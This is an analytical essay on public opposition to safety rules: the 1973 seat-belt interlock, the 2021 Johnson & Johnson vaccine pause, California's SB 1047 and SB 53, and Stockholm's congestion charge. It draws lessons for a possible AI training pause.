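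## Safety rules that met public opposition

A company's board can interview many of the people who might undo its decision, but millions of strangers can undo a regulator's rule by disconnecting a device, refusing a vaccine or writing to legislators, who can repeal it. Regulators can usually test the public's reaction beforehand, though the American government did very little testing in 1973.

### Cars that wouldn't start

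From 15 August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have an *ignition interlock*, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes it as a stopgap until air bags were ready. Drivers had defeated an earlier stopgap, a buzzer and warning light, by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them. The interlock checked that the driver sat down before buckling up, so neither trick worked.

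The agency's main evidence was a single study of rental cars. Here are its results beside later observations of ordinary traffic in six metropolitan areas:

| Equipment | Belt use in rental cars, before the rule | Belt use in ordinary traffic, after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Buzzer and light | 49–51% | 25–28% |
| Interlock | 56% | 59% |

The study's estimate of belt use was nearly right for the interlock but far too high for the buzzer, because people rarely tamper with rental cars. The interlock therefore looked only slightly better than the buzzer it replaced, although it doubled belt use on ordinary roads.

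In the same study, a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and those with the more demanding systems were more likely to say so. A third of a year's new-car buyers would be several million people. On the road, 41% of drivers in 1974 cars weren't wearing belts, so they had either bypassed the interlock or unbuckled after starting the car.

NHTSA had planned for drivers who would cheat the sensors, but drivers also wrote to Congress. Time's *SAFETY* reports that House members, impressed by the volume and vehemence of the letters, voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Marist Poll links the opposition partly to low belt use, as 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time. The interlock made most drivers change a habit whenever they started the car, even to idle the engine or move a few yards.

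Congress banned mandatory interlocks in a law dated 27 October 1974, 14 months after the rule took effect. The law also prohibited NHTSA from requiring buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. When the agency tested the eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock, 13.1% of drivers wore belts with it and 12.8% without it. In 1999 the agency turned down a petition for stronger reminders because, according to the Transportation Research Board, it still had no authority to require them. The revolt also endangered air bags. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reports that the legislators drafting the ban also had to consider whether the government could make carmakers install them.

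A failed measure can leave a regulator worse off than if it had done nothing. The defeat of the seat belt interlock ruled out stronger reminders for 25 years. A failed training pause could similarly discredit later attempts.

A trial in a few thousand privately owned cars would have shown how many people disconnected the device and how angry it made them. It might not have shown that they would write to Congress, but a regulator that learns its rule is likely to anger several million people should at least ask who they will complain to.

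### A ten-day vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, reported six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. The usual treatment for clots could kill these patients, so the agencies wanted time to warn doctors.

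Officials expected the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations to last "a matter of days". The White House's COVID-19 coordinator, Jeffrey Zients, predicted no "significant impact" on the vaccination programme, KFF Health News reported. The administration said the pause should make people more confident in vaccines, while a growing number of state officials feared it would make them less confident. When a reporter asked about vaccine hesitancy, the head of the Food and Drug Administration stressed the agency's commitment to vaccination and safety but cited no survey (Rev, *FDA, CDC Press Conference on Pause of Johnson & Johnson Vaccine Transcript*, 2021).

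The U.S. agencies lifted the pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after ten days. Hardly anyone had fought it. *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?* (Jacobson, 2021) cites a poll in which 91% of people had heard of the pause, and 88% of those called it responsible. State officials feared it would put people off vaccines in general, and researchers disagree about whether it did.

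*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, gives the most alarming estimate. It estimates that the pause prevented 1.2 million first doses a week, so that 11 million fewer people had received a vaccine by mid-June. By this estimate, the pause could have led to as many as 500 deaths from COVID-19, far more than the blood clots would have caused.

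Studies of attitudes found much less damage. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used Census Bureau surveys and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports no negative effect in a poll of 1,143 unvaccinated people interviewed before and after the pause.

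Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated people. About 62% were hesitant before the pause, 67% during it and 66% afterwards. Most of the apparent rise came from a change in who was still unvaccinated, because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group throughout. The unvaccinated fell from 68% of everyone surveyed to 64% and then 61%. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the hesitant share of all adults, which was about 42% before the pause, 43% during it and 40% after.

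The same change makes Kohler's estimate doubtful. He had to model how many people would have sought vaccination without a pause, during the weeks when supply was overtaking demand. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of people still keen to be vaccinated. If a model put the point when supply overtook demand slightly too late, it would count the resulting slowdown as an effect of the pause.

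The differences between states don't settle the question. Advisory Board (2021) reported that daily vaccinations fell by more than 30% in Georgia and South Carolina but were still climbing in California. Southern states may have run out of willing people sooner, or their residents may have trusted the health agencies less. Among unvaccinated people who distrusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 64% told Salmon's team that the pause made them less willing to take one of the other vaccines, compared with 22% of those who trusted the agency.

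Europe is a better comparison because some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others didn't. In *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, Jain and Lorgelly (2022) found that vaccination fell by less than 1% after a pause, a change that wasn't statistically significant. So an effect as large as Kohler's seems unlikely in America, though a smaller one is possible.

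The pause damaged the reputation of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Jacobson reports that the share of Americans who considered it safe dropped from 52% to 37%, while opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 33% to 17% among people who were unsure about vaccination.

Nearly half of Salmon's unvaccinated respondents said that information about the pause made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43% said the same of the other vaccines. Yet overall hesitancy hardly changed, probably because many of these respondents had never intended to get vaccinated. For other forecasts, then, people's own reports of whether news changed their minds are unreliable.

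The wording of official information also mattered. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed people text that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 58% of the 557 respondents guessed there had been 100 or more cases, when there had been only six. A company that pauses training over "some concerning results" may lead its staff and customers to imagine much worse ones.

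### California's AI safety bill

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

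The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and then AI companies and investors campaigned against it. Wiener tried to win them over. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he amended the bill heavily on 15 August after advice from industry, dropping a proposed state agency and the penalty for perjury. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic's involvement led to amendments that made clear that a company wouldn't be punished unless its model harmed the public.

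The amendments won over some critics, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour, so a forecaster who treated each company as one stakeholder would have missed these internal disagreements. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, up from one opposing vote in the Senate before the concessions.

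Senator Scott Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming public support, and even more among tech workers. A poll for the Economic Security Project, whose Californian arm co-sponsored the bill, found 78% of American voters in favour. But a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% of respondents in favour and 46% against. The chamber's wording was clearly slanted. The chamber told respondents that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. But most voters probably knew little about the bill, so the favourable polls also measured reactions to a short description and were weak evidence that anyone would punish a governor for a veto.

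Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, which could give the public a "false sense of security". Wiener had used the same focus on large models to defend the bill, pointing out that most startups were exempt. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) also notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that Newsom was also considering the industry.

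Wiener's supporters could count votes in the legislature, but the outcome depended on Newsom. Overriding his veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly had fallen six votes short of that. Newsom had said publicly in mid-September that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, which gave forecasters a good reason to lower the odds that the bill would become law.

Newsom announced an expert review of AI risks along with the veto, and Wiener used the review's conclusions to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for catastrophic harm.

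SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The month before, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could still override them.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to the most powerful models regardless of how people use them, so the objection in the veto message can't have been decisive by itself. The governor more likely signed SB 53 because it required much less of the companies. The leading ones already published safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The veto didn't rule out a milder measure later, as the interlock's defeat did, and may even have helped by prompting the review.

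### Opposition that faded

Stockholm charged drivers for crossing into the city centre in a trial from January to July 2006. The Green party had forced the trial through in exchange for supporting the national government, although Stockholm's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes how the heated debate that followed made opinion even more negative. It changed once people could see the results:

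| Time | Support |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | 36% (43% in another poll) |
| Last poll during the trial | 54% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 52–53% |
| 2007, after the charge became permanent | 66% |

All the figures except the 43% come from Corporate Knights and ACCESS Magazine (2016). The polls used different questions and samples, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a gain of 11 to 18 points by the end of the trial suggests that opinion did shift.

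Stockholm probably approved its congestion charge because residents voted after trying it. Edinburgh voted before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected it, as Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* points out. If Stockholm had voted in 2005, it would very likely have rejected the charge too. But experience with a charge doesn't always raise support. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support declined in Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013. Gothenburg had less congestion before the charge, so drivers there had less to gain.

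One explanation for the change in Stockholm is that people saw traffic improve. Beforehand, they knew what they would pay but could only guess whether congestion would fall. The drop was large and visible within days.

The psychologist Kristin Laurin tested another explanation, that people look for reasons to like what they can no longer avoid. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared attitudes in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it had begun, and Ontarians did the same with new limits on where people could smoke. Americans also viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his 2017 inauguration than just before it. Everyone had known about these changes for weeks or months, and a few days gave them little time to experience any benefits. According to the Association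 for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concluded that people start "twisting" their perceptions to feel better as soon as an expected change arrives.

Laurin's studies show that attitudes improve as soon as a rule takes effect, but not how long the improvement lasts or whether it is large enough to stop a determined opponent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* adds that the improvement may depend on the person and the issue.

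A third mechanism is strategic. Telling a pollster that you oppose a rule might help to stop it before it is adopted, but complaining achieves less once the rule is in place and you have adjusted to it.

All three give reasons to think that a survey taken before a measure takes effect overstates lasting resistance. American seat-belt laws fit this pattern. In a 1978 survey, the public preferred automatic protection, such as air bags, to interlocks or fines for not wearing a belt by two to one. By 1992, 42 states had made belts compulsory, and observed use had risen from 14% in 1984 to 62%. But opinion had 14 years to change for other reasons, and carmakers lobbied hard for the laws, so the survey may have been accurate in 1978.

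Belt use in cars with the interlock, by contrast, was highest at first and fell as more owners disconnected it. Drivers who paid the Stockholm charge got a quicker journey the same morning, whereas the interlock annoyed drivers on every trip and helped them only in a crash. A training pause resembles the interlock because, if it works, nothing goes wrong and researchers see only the idle computers.

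A rule also has to last long enough for opinion to improve. Support in Stockholm was lowest shortly before the trial, and the politicians had scheduled the vote for after the trial. OpenAI's board faced a revolt within three days of dismissing Altman. A board can copy Stockholm by setting a date to review a pause and refusing to reconsider it earlier, but only if the board can withstand the first few weeks.

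### When backlash occurs

In *Countermobilization*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2023) argues that policies provoke backlash by imposing losses, overreaching or threatening arrangements that people value. In a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) summarises his three conditions for backlash: opponents need a motive, usually a loss they can see; the means to organise; and an opportunity, such as a court or legislature that might take their side. Patashnik also examines policies that provoked no backlash, including the bailout of failed American savings banks.

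Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) doubt that the public turns against a policy as often as politicians and journalists say. They gave each of 2,402 people one of four news stories at random, about a court legalising gay marriage, a legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or gun control. The stories on gay rights didn't make people more hostile, not even evangelical Christians. Opinion also hardly changed after the US Supreme Court's two rulings in favour of gay marriage in June 2013.

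But organised opposition to gay rights did exist. In 2010 Iowa's voters removed three judges who had helped legalise gay marriage there. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elite Mobilization* that such episodes come mainly from leaders and interest groups rousing people who already agree with them. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since some earlier studies found that support for gay rights fell after court rulings.

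Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bishin and colleagues define backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in public opinion. Patashnik counts a much wider range of resistance, so wide that SoRelle asks whether it includes ordinary lobbying. A forecaster trying to predict whether a rule will be reversed needs a definition closer to Patashnik's, because that can happen without anyone changing their mind. But Bishin's work is a reason to be wary when opponents claim that the public will revolt.

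The interlock is the hardest of the three cases for Bishin's account to explain. House members were responding to a flood of letters from motorists, and there is little sign that an organised campaign started it. The reaction doesn't quite meet his definition of backlash either, since most drivers had never worn belts and the public later accepted laws that required them. The difference is probably that the interlock inconvenienced its opponents every day, which a ruling on gay marriage does not do. Patashnik's account fits better, because drivers had an obvious motive and Congress gave them an opportunity. They had no money or organisation, but there were several million of them, and writing letters proved to be sufficient means.

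The vaccine pause fits Bishin's account fairly well. State officials warned of a public reaction that mostly didn't appear, although trust in one vaccine did collapse, which shows that opinion about a particular product can shift quickly. Patashnik's conditions also help explain why nobody organised against the pause. People could get two other vaccines, so few lost anything, and the pause lasted only ten days, which left little time to organise. South Africa, which also paused the vaccine that April, had far fewer alternatives, so the American result may not apply there.

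Both accounts fit SB 1047. As Patashnik would expect, a few companies and investors faced most of the costs, had plenty of money and needed to persuade only the governor. As Bishin would expect, industry leaders and politicians led the campaign against the bill, while the public mildly favoured it or paid no attention. The case therefore does little to help choose between the two accounts, and SoRelle might call it lobbying instead of backlash.

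SB 53 is better evidence of which of Patashnik's conditions matters most. In 2025 the companies were at least as rich as the year before, and the same governor could still have vetoed the bill, so they had the means and the opportunity to stop it. But they had much less to lose if it passed.
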